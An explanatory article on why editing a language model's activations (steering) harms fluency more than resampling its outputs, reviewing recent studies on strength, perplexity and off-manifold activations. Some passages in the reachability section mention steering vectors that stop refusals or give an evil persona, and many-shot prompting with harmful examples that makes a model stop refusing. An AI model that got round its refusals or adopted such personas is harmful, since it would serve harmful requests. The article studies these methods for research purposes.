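# Why editing a language model's activations harms fluency more than resampling its outputs

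## What is the difference between editing activations and resampling outputs?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its behaviour comes mostly from training, which is slow and expensive, but people who run a model can also change what it writes without retraining it. They can edit its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, to steer the text towards some topic, tone or trait. Or they can resample, which means letting the model write normally several times and keeping the output that best meets the goal. Researchers have used such methods to make models more truthful or less harmful. The two approaches seem to have different side effects on the prose.

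### How a model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. More precisely, the model gives probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "So long and thanks for", the token "all" is likely and "of" is not.

The network gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that every value is positive and they add up to 1. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, where logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then samples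 a token, which means it picks one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it samples a token that marks the end.

Sampling can cause fluency problems even when nobody edits the activations. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce generic, often repetitive text. Sampling from the full distribution occasionally picks one of the many odd, low-probability tokens, which makes the sentence strange. The most common compromise is to divide the logits by a temperature below 1, which favours the more likely tokens. A model's "ordinary text" therefore depends on the sampling settings.

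The logits come at the end of a long stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. For each token the network holds a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector is the token's activation at that layer. Every layer reads the vector, computes two things from it and adds them back in:

new h = h + attention output + feedforward output

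Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part works on the token's own vector. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which the network converts into logits after the last layer. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, anything added at layer 10 is still there at layer 30 unless a later layer cancels it. Because attention reads earlier tokens, a change to one token's activation can also reach all the tokens after it.

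### Editing: adding a vector to the stream

Steering, the main kind of edit, is based on the hypothesis that networks represent a concept, such as honesty or carrots, as a direction in activation space. If so, moving an activation along that direction should make the concept more prominent in the text.

A standard way to find the direction is a difference of means. Take one set of texts that express the concept and another set that do not, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. Average each set and subtract:

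v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average with the concept, μ₋ is the average without it, and v is the steering vector. While the model writes, the software changes the activation h at that layer by the rule that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give as their starting point:

h → h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

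The earliest simple version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference between two prompts, for example one for love and one for hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over many pairs to reduce noise. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so that little besides the behaviour of interest varied. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) had language models write 1,000 contrasting stories for each side of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as intellectual honesty about limits and overclaiming.

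Papers differ on where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt; layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller of their two Llama 2 chat models. Scherbakov and colleagues also add it at every generated position, and try each layer in the middle third of the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position of the prompt. The scale of α differs too. Panickssery and colleagues illustrate their method with multipliers of 2 and −2, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues go as far as 200. These values can't be compared without knowing the length of v, because the size of the edit depends on both. Scherbakov and colleagues first rescale v to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so α = 0.5 means adding a vector half that long.

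*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that once a steering vector is added, the model computes all later components and tokens from the steered activations. The vector affects the logits directly because the residual stream carries it to the output. It also affects them indirectly, because later layers work on changed inputs and later tokens read the altered activations through attention. The sampled words also carry the effect forward, since each one joins the text from which the model predicts the next.

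### Resampling: choosing among finished texts

Resampling starts from the base distribution, the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to outputs for a prompt. This distribution has the symbol π.

Rejection sampling draws whole outputs from π until one passes an acceptance test. The test can be deterministic or random. In the version that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses as a baseline, the sampler accepts an output with a probability proportional to its score.

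Best-of-n draws a fixed number n of outputs, scores each with a reward (a number for how well the output meets the goal) and returns the highest scorer, even if none of them is good. More draws raise the chance that at least one output is good, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scoring still has to identify it.

Controlled decoding intervenes while the text is being generated. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues train a separate scorer to predict the final reward from a partial text, and use its predictions to raise or lower the probability of each candidate token. Their blockwise version draws several short continuations from the unmodified model, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats the process from there.

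Controlled decoding is hard to place in either category. It doesn't edit activations, but its token-by-token form changes the next-token probabilities at every step, much as steering does.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone gives a model the prompt "Tell a story." and wants the story to be about carrots. The obvious approach is to ask for carrots in the prompt. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), who use this example in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that prompting worked better than steering for this sort of task but worse for removing toxic language. The carrot story can stand in for goals that prompting does not reliably achieve.

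To edit, one needs a carrot vector. Macocco and colleagues had a model write 400 sentences about carrots, some of them facts and some of them tiny stories, and took sentences about other concepts for contrast. With their version of Panickssery and colleagues' method, the software adds the resulting vectors at every new token. Words to do with carrots become likelier, and with luck a gardener appears and digs one up. But the push does not let up once the carrot has arrived. The software adds the same vectors at the next token and the one after, even where the grammar calls for a verb or a full stop. One of the edited models in the study, a small one called SmolLM3-3B, produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", again and again. (That particular edit applied a learned linear map to the activations instead of adding a fixed vector, so it is an example of editing in general and not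 of the formula above.)

Resampling generates stories from the unmodified model and filters them for the wanted feature, such as a carrot. Suppose, for illustration, that one story in fifty features a carrot. Rejection sampling then needs 50 stories on average to get one. Best-of-n with n = 20 has a carrot story to choose from only about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and otherwise returns a story without carrots. Resampling can therefore generate dozens of stories for each one it returns, while editing generates only one. Still, the selected story comes from the model's ordinary computation, whereas an edit changes the states from which the model computes each token.

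### How far the probabilities have moved

Both routes change which texts come out and how often. The usual measure of the change is KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it as the average, over outputs from the new distribution q, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For a single token that is a sum over the vocabulary:

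KL(q‖π) = Σ q(z) ln( q(z) / π(z) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary is completing the sentence "The gardener picked up a", and an intervention doubles the probability of "carrot" by shifting probability from "basket".

| Next token | Before (π) | After (q) | q × ln(q/π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| basket | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.168 |
| carrot | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.277 |
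| shovel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.000 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.109** |

The divergence is 0.109 nats. It would be 0 if nothing had changed, and infinite if q gave any probability to a token with zero probability under π. Swapping "before" and "after" changes the total to 0.097 nats. Divergence adds up over a text, so a shift of this size at each of 100 tokens comes to about 10.9 nats.

Beirami and colleagues explain that people want the KL divergence to be small because a model that has changed only a little should have kept most of its abilities. But KL divergence does not measure fluency. "The gardener picked up a carrot" is as good a sentence as the one with the basket, yet moving towards it still gives a KL divergence of 0.109 nats.

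### Fluency, relevance and success

A carrot story can fail on fluency, relevance or success. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is. Relevance is whether the text responds to the prompt, here by telling a story. Success is whether it meets the goal of the edit or the filter, here by being about carrots.

Macocco and colleagues had a large language model score each of these separately from 0 to 2. They told it to ignore grammar when judging relevance or success, and to ignore relevance when judging fluency. Other researchers make similar distinctions. The judge in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts an output as relevant if it engages with the request, even if it is clumsy or mistaken. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used human raters, who were told to count a concept as present even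 when the text forces it into an unrelated topic.

A text can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Macocco and colleagues print several short texts that show this when read as answers to "Tell a story." A text that runs "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" is about carrots but is neither fluent nor a story. A remark that carrots are a good source of beta-carotene is fluent and about carrots but tells no story. A tale of a young rabbit who dreamed of the sun is a good story but has no carrots in it. An automatic measure of similarity to the word "carrot" gave the repetitive text 0.600 and the beta-carotene text 0.542, so choosing by that score alone would favor the worse text.

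Some researchers, such as Scherbakov and colleagues, combine the three scores by taking their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any score is 0 and 1.5 for scores of 2, 2 and 1. The mean is useful for choosing a layer and a strength, but it doesn't show whether a text lost a point for fluency or for missing the concept.

Keeping the scores separate also helps make the comparison fair. An edit with α = 0 and best-of-n with n = 1 both leave the model's ordinary sampling unchanged. Raising α or n should increase success at the goal, but with some downside. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because both human readers and their scoring model judged the text worse when the multipliers were larger. A weak edit that barely brings in the carrot may therefore read better than a best-of-n winner chosen by a poor reward. The claim to test is that edited text is less fluent than resampled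 text when the two methods succeed equally often at the goal and respond equally well to the prompt.

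## How much fluency do edits cost, and how is the loss measured?

Fluency loss depends mostly on the strength of the edit. A weak edit may do almost no harm, while a strong one can reduce the output to a few repeated words. Most researchers measure the loss by asking another language model to judge the text. Some also use automatic statistics, one of which fails to detect the kind of damage that edits tend to cause.

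The studies in this section compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning (further training that changes the model itself), not with resampling. Prompting is still a useful comparison because a prompted model computes its activations in the ordinary way.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests as a chatbot does. The researchers tried to add 60 concepts, consisting of ten categories such as "vegetable" and five members of each. For every combination of concept, model and method, they drew 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens, using short prompts like "Describe a place."

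The researchers compared three steering methods. The first was the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. The second, ITI, takes its direction from a classifier trained to distinguish activations with the concept from those without it. The third, Linear AcT, learns a linear map that makes activations without the concept resemble those with it. For prompting, the researchers put a sentence such as "You are an expert of X" before the request. For fine-tuning, they trained the model briefly on 400 sentences about the concept.

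OLMo2, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored the outputs from 0 to 2. To check its scores, the researchers scored 1,200 of the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. OLMo2's fluency score matched the human score in 1,004 of the 1,188 cases they tabulated and differed by two points in only 15. Its relevance scores were less reliable. When asked to "Explain a belief", some models defined the word "belief", and OLMo2 gave these answers full marks but the researchers did not.

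On the base models, fluency and relevance fell substantially whenever steering successfully added the concept. Much of the loss came from repetition within a single output. The Panickssery method had the best balance of the three, but prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more clearly about the concept. The sampling settings may have made repetition worse, since they limited sampling to the most likely tokens (those that together held 60% of the probability) and included no repetition penalty, but every method used the same settings.

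The instruction-tuned models, by contrast, produced fluent steered outputs, with average scores close to 2, but most of these were indistinguishable from unsteered outputs. Given "Imagine a world", a tuned model would describe a world but leave out the concept it was steered toward. The high scores are therefore poor evidence that editing is harmless to fluency, because most of the edits had no noticeable effect.

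Steering did better at reducing toxicity than at adding concepts. When Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic language, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, and steering had at least a mild effect on tuned models. But the fluency scores come from the experiments that added concepts, so they don't measure how well the detoxified text read.

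### Why perplexity misses a loop of carrots

Many steering papers check fluency with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Natural text should be fairly predictable, so high perplexity suggests that the text is broken. Macocco and colleagues scored the text with a separate, unedited model because steering might distort the steered model's own probabilities.

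Repetition can lower perplexity because repeated text is very predictable. Suppose a steered model writes ten tokens and the scoring model gives each a probability of 1 in 20, for a perplexity of 20. The steered model then repeats those ten tokens nine more times, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the whole text drops to about 1.4, so the loop scores as far more fluent than the original ten tokens.

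The same thing happened with the real outputs. Here are the perplexities of four of the texts that Macocco and colleagues print:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots and beta-carotene | 5.15 |
| A young rabbit who dreamed of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst of the four texts has the lowest perplexity, which is the best score. The question about the carrot's sound is grammatical, but it has the highest perplexity because it is short and its last word is unexpected.

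Across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0, where 1 would mean that both measures gave the same order. Perplexity could be low for clear, simple prose or for text stuck in a loop, and high for nonsense or for original writing. Fine-tuning tended to raise perplexity by making the prose more inventive. For example, one fine-tuned model, asked to describe a sound when its concept was socks, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

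A much simpler statistic, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. If the sentence is repeated ten times, the ratio falls to 6/100, or 0.06.

The ratio worked well here because repetition was the main problem, but it has weaknesses as a general measure of fluency. A random list of different words would score a perfect 1. Longer texts also naturally reuse more words, so the ratio is only comparable between texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage from better methods.

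Perplexity checks are still common. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 for steered text and 13.98 for unsteered text, and interprets this as minimal degradation. Its separate counts of repetition and gibberish are better evidence, because prose can be bad even when perplexity changes only slightly.

Perplexity can also measure how well a steered model predicts ordinary text, rather than score the text it writes. A researcher gives the model the text and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. Repetitive loops can't lower this perplexity, because the steered model isn't writing anything. A large rise means that the edit has made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

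But this version also counts some harmless changes as damage. In the gardener example from the previous section, an intervention raised the probability of "carrot" from 0.20 to 0.40 at the expense of "basket". If the test text comes from the unmodified model, the logarithm of the perplexity at that token rises on average by KL(π‖q), which is 0.097 nats, so perplexity rises by about 10% even though the sentences are as good as before. The measure can also miss problems that build up as the steered model writes, because each prediction follows words that the steered model did not generate. The two kinds of perplexity are not interchangeable, and neither can replace reading the output.

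### How the loss grows with strength

A single fluency score for steering means little without the steering strength used. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested a fixed range of strengths from −5 to 5 on thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers while steering vectors pushed the summaries towards a topic, a sentiment, toxicity, or simpler or more complex language.

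They relied mainly on automatic measures, but they also had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. Its fluency rating covered grammar and coherence too. These are some of the results for steering towards simpler language (positive strengths) or more complex language (negative ones):

| Strength | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
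| −1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Here, an edit could be effective with little loss of fluency, but only within a narrow range of strengths. A strength of −1 made the language much more complex, lowering simplicity from 0.80 to 0.17, and reduced fluency by only 0.04. A strength of −2 changed simplicity only slightly more but cut fluency by more than half. A strength of 2 was worse than a strength of 1 on all three scores.

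As the steering strength rose, the models first began to invent facts that suited the target. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment might include happy events that weren't in the article. These sentences can still be fluent, so a fluency score alone wouldn't reveal the problem. At higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the steering direction.

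Toxicity was the worst case. The models had been safety-trained against it, and steering had little effect until the strength reached about 2, by which point the text was already breaking down into repeated toxic words. Steering changed sentiment and readability at much lower strengths. This suggests that the loss of fluency depends partly on how hard it is to steer the model toward the change.

Braun and colleagues found that prompting had almost no effect on text quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models, but the two were about equal in larger ones. Combining them reduced the steering strength needed. For Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed the sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. Their automatic measure of repetition, the share of word pairs that are different, roughly followed the judge's fluency scores, though it slightly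 penalises simple writing for its smaller vocabulary.

Another study gives steering a more favourable result. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked two instruction-tuned models to write one question about a debate topic from a set of 200. Steering alone determined which of seven types of question they wrote, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge model classified each question by type and gave it a score from 0 to 5 for fluency and for having the form of a question.

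As steering strength increased, more questions were of the intended type. For most types, fluency fell little at first, but it dropped at higher strengths. On Llama 3.1 8B, questions about causes and evidence deteriorated earlier than the others. Morise suggests this is because the model rarely asks such questions unprompted, so steering has to push it further from its natural output.

Morise set a minimum for the fluency and form score and reported the best success rate among the steering strengths that met it, rather than the best at any strength. For Gemma 2 9B the minimum was 4.9 out of 5. Steering at layer 31 still produced the intended type at least 80% of the time for all seven types, and at least 92% for six of them. Prompting did better on two types and worse on the other five, with a success rate of only 25.5% for questions about the scope of a claim.

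On Llama, where steering had to keep a fluency and form score of at least 4.5, the results were more mixed. Only 44% of the steered questions about causes were of the right type, against 85.5% with a prompt. But prompting scored 4.08 on fluency and form for two of the types, which is below the minimum for steering. The algorithm that produced the vectors also limits how far they depart from general text, so they were not ordinary steering vectors. Setting a minimum score is a good way to report results, because it prevents a method from raising its success rate at the expense of fluency.

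Other work finds a similar turning point. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering against toxicity or towards fear and sadness levels off as the strength increases, while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse beyond the chosen setting. The method's results also benefit from corrections that keep activations near their normal range. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity changed little at the best strengths for its reasoning tasks, about 0.4 to 0.6, and that serious damage began only at 0.8. The numbers are not comparable between papers, but in both cases the best setting comes before the steep loss.

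### What an average leaves out

Some of the most striking figures against steering are averages that mix fluency with other things, or weak edits with strong ones.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. They gave each model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. A judge scored each output from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. For each concept, they chose the strength with the best overall score on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

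Prompting had an average overall score of 0.894, compared with 0.239 for adding a difference of means, the standard method from the previous section. A learned steering method called ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, much higher than difference of means but still below prompting. The search over strengths should have given the steering methods an advantage over prompting, which got only one attempt.

An average of 0.239 means that at least three-quarters of the steered outputs scored 0 on at least one of the three measures, because an output that scores at least 1 on all three has a harmonic mean of at least 1. We can't tell from the average whether that measure was fluency. Many outputs may have been fluent but lacked the concept, or been fluent and about the concept but unrelated to the instruction. Wu and colleagues report that stronger steering steadily lowered relevance for every method. *Beyond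 Steering Vector* (2026) describes the same steady decline for fluency in its summary of earlier work.

The gap looks even larger in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, covering personality traits, harmful behaviours, writing styles, social types such as pirates, and public figures. GPT-4.1 scored the outputs from 0 to 100. Coherence, which included fluency and logical consistency, averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

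These are averages "across all trials", and the strengths ranged from 1 to 20. At the highest strengths, coherence was close to zero. These trials would pull the average down even if nobody would choose such a setting in practice, so the figure of 49.3 may greatly overstate how much a well-chosen edit reduces coherence. Bas and Novak don't give the coherence score at the best strength for each behaviour, which a fair comparison with prompting would need.

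Their curves are more useful, and show that coherence fell steadily as steering strength increased, while the target behaviour became stronger at first and then weaker. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed, presumably because averaging had removed some of the noise.

Steering's success also depended on the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the target behaviour and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A vector may make a model sound anxious or agreeable, but it is less effective at supplying the facts of Marie Curie's life.

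Averages over one set of prompts may also understate the damage from steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures fluency loss against the same model without steering, so faults the model already had aren't attributed to the edit. Its main prompting method lost only 0.014 points of fluency while raising the concept score by 0.957. On prompts in other languages, the target effect usually carried over, but the loss of fluency grew for 9 of the 13 methods and the loss of relevance for 11, so a steering strength that looks safe in one language may do more damage in another.

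### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

Macocco and colleagues concluded that tuned models are much harder to steer than base models. But other researchers have steered tuned models successfully, including Panickssery and colleagues, who worked with the chat versions of Llama 2. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Study | Where the edit goes | Choice of strength | Result on tuned models |
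|---|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues | Many layers, inside the attention or normalisation steps | No search reported for steering | Concept barely appears; text stays fluent |
| Wu and colleagues | Residual stream, one layer | Best of 14 for each concept | Some success, but below prompting |
| Braun and colleagues | Residual stream, middle to late layers | Fixed range from −5 to 5 | Topic, sentiment and readability change |
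| Morise | Residual stream, one layer | Best result above a minimum fluency score | Often as good as prompting or better |

Steering strength is the most likely explanation. The same strength can have a large effect on a base model and almost none on a tuned one. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best setting where a method allows it, but they report no search for their own steering methods. Braun and colleagues' toxicity results show that testing only one strength could be misleading, because models seemed immune to the vector at strength 1 but produced toxic, broken text at strength 5.

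It also matters whether the target fits the instructions. A question about causes satisfies a request for a question, so Morise could steer the model without working against its instructions. Putting a carrot into an answer to "Imagine a world" means adding something the user never mentioned, and tuned models are trained to stick to the request. The concepts that Wu and colleagues used were also often unrelated to the instructions, and their steering scores were low even after the search over strengths.

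Findings on model size also conflict. Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew, whereas Braun and colleagues found that larger models were easier to control and lost less quality. Using a fixed steering strength could again explain some of this conflict, if larger models need stronger steering but can also tolerate it. None of the four studies varied the strength, location and target separately on the same pair of base and tuned models, so this explanation remains a guess.

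## Do edits push activations outside their normal range, and is that the cause?

Strong edits push activations outside their normal range, and researchers have made steered text more fluent by moving the activations back. Leaving the normal range is therefore probably one cause of the damage. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because some activations that no real text could produce still lead to fluent sentences.

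The hypothesis starts from the fact that, during training, each layer receives only activations that earlier layers compute from real text. Training adjusts the layer so that its outputs help predict that text, but does nothing to make those outputs sensible for other activations. An edit can create one of these off-distribution activations, which later layers then have to process.

Suppose a later layer has a unit that stays at zero unless one number in the activation exceeds 5, and that real text never takes this number above 3. Training can't correct what the unit does when it is on, since it is never on. An edit that raises the number from 2 to 4 leaves the unit off, but a stronger edit that raises it to 8 switches the unit on, which adds an arbitrary vector to the residual stream.

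Real activations seem to fill only a small and often curved part of the space of possible vectors, which researchers call the activation manifold. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered activations drift away from this manifold in length or direction as steering gets stronger or edits accumulate over many tokens, and this drift causes the repetition and the rise in perplexity.

### Can any prompt produce a steered activation?

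One test of whether an activation is normal is whether any prompt could produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce a given steered activation. (A function from prompts to activations is surjective if every possible activation has a prompt that produces it.)

The proof compares the steered activation on one prompt, r̃, with the ordinary activation on another prompt, r′. Their squared distance is

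g = ‖r′ − r̃‖²

and the two activations match only where g = 0. With the prompts fixed, g depends on the model's weights. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, a common choice, g is real-analytic, which means that a Taylor series reproduces it exactly around every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume. For example, sin x is zero at every multiple of π, but a number picked at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of being one of those multiples.

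So Mishra and colleagues only had to find one setting of the weights at which g is above zero. This was easy for a random steering vector, because they could set the vector to zero and use Nikolaou and colleagues' earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never share an activation. A difference-of-means vector is harder because it also depends on the weights, so Mishra and colleagues constructed suitable weights by hand, switching off most of the network and choosing the token vectors so that a mismatch remained.

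Models start training from random weights, which avoid the zero set with probability 1, and the earlier proof covers any finite amount of training. There are only countably many prompts, so ruling out each one with probability 1 rules out all of them with probability 1. A vector designed to match another prompt's activation can succeed at one token, but at the next token the activations almost surely differ again.

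The researchers then looked for matching prompts on three chat models, none larger than about a billion parameters. They used one vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position.

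SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers made it choose the nearest token instead, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and that prompt produced the unsteered answer. The edit seems to move an activation into a region near the original that no prompt's activations occupy, rather than towards the activations of another prompt.

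SipIt assumes the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried much longer prompts. They put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers in front of the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

In another test, they told the model to copy a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its activations didn't match those from the steered run. The same words can therefore come from ordinary or off-distribution activations, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text.

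### Why reachability is the wrong test for damage

The theorem applies to an edit of any size. Prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and the activations they can produce are isolated points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An edit with α = 0.000001 moves activations off these points just as one with α = 100 does. But the tiny edit would hardly change the next-token probabilities, because the later layers compute continuous functions. On a real computer, rounding might even erase the edit. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover that case, although the experiments gave similar results on a model with heavily rounded weights.

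Mishra and colleagues' theorem reveals little about fluency, because it applies equally to strengths that produce readable text and strengths that produce garbage. For the evil persona, they used a strength of 1 on the Llama and Gemma models because the outputs at 2 were garbage. At 1, the Llama model gave nasty but readable career advice.

Reachable activations can also accompany terrible text. A prompt that repeats "carrots are carrot" a hundred times produces reachable activations by definition, and a model may well continue the loop. Unlike editing, resampling always produces reachable activations, because the prompt plus the words written so far is itself a possible prompt, but that doesn't guarantee good prose.

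The damage must instead depend on how far an edited activation is from those that ordinary text is likely to produce. Mishra and colleagues leave the study of this kind of distance to future work.

The effect of moving activations outside their normal range depends on the direction as well as the distance. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless and "pernicious" departures from that range. A harmless departure can lie in directions that don't affect what later layers compute. A pernicious one switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences behaviour after an edit, like the unit in the example above. The distinction comes from research on whether interventions reveal how a model really works, but it applies to fluency too. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*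 (2026) notes, distance from the manifold doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of departure, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean harm.

### Moving edited activations back

The most direct test is to move edited activations back towards the normal range and see whether the text improves. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* using a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it on one billion residual-stream activations, collected by running web pages through a Llama model. For the larger Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, they took the activations from layer 15, in the middle of the network.

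A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes a real activation z with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

The mixture is the clean activation at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The diffusion model learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation z to the noise ε. It can turn a noisy vector into a realistic activation by taking small steps in the opposite direction.

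To repair a steered activation, the software does the following at each token:

1. It adds the steering vector as usual, giving h + αv.
2. It standardises the result, using the average and spread of real activations.
3. It mixes this half and half with random noise (t = 0.5).
4. The diffusion model removes the noise over 20 steps.
5. The software undoes the standardisation and passes the activation to the next layer.

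The noise destroys much of the detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with detail typical of real activations. The broader content, including the steered concept, should survive. More noise would let the diffusion model correct more of the activation, but would also erase more of its content.

The repair can only be as good as the diffusion model's approximation of real activations. Luo and colleagues tested that approximation by generating 50,000 activations from pure noise and measuring their Fréchet distance from real ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. This gap remained even though the generated and real activations looked almost the same in a two-dimensional plot.

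The main test used steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, each with its own direction. Luo and colleagues steered the base model with 500 randomly chosen features at ten strengths. A judge model scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept and for fluency. Across the strengths, the two scores trace a curve that shows how much fluency falls as the concept score rises. The repair moved this curve outward, so text with the same concept score was more fluent.

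In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for" in a loop. With the repair, it wrote a complete sentence about following an association's testing methods.

Luo and colleagues also steered the instruction-tuned Llama towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and scored 200 answers for each persona at each steering strength. The repair again improved the trade-off for all three, even though the diffusion model was trained only on the base model's activations.

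When the researchers changed steered activations to be more like real ones, the text improved, which is causal evidence for the hypothesis. But the text was still worse than ordinary text. Their paired examples of the evil persona, with and without the repair, come from settings that scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. The remaining damage may come partly from the diffusion model, which treats each token's activation separately and so can't repair the relations between tokens, and partly from another cause.

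The repair also does a little damage of its own. Luo and colleagues applied the noising and denoising to real activations, with no steering, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text:

| Replacement for the real activation | Rise in loss, base model | Rise in loss, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the diffusion repair | 0.0513 | 0.0860 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.1976 | 0.2224 |

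The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so rises of 0.0513 and 0.0860 increase perplexity by about 5% and 9%. That increase matters little if the edit would otherwise ruin the text, but for a weak edit it could cancel the benefit of the repair. In their sentiment experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the repair helped most at large strengths, and they averaged those results over vectors at least as long as a typical activation. The evidence that edits do harm by leaving the normal range is therefore strongest for very large edits and weaker for mild ones.

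### Does the repair just weaken the edit?

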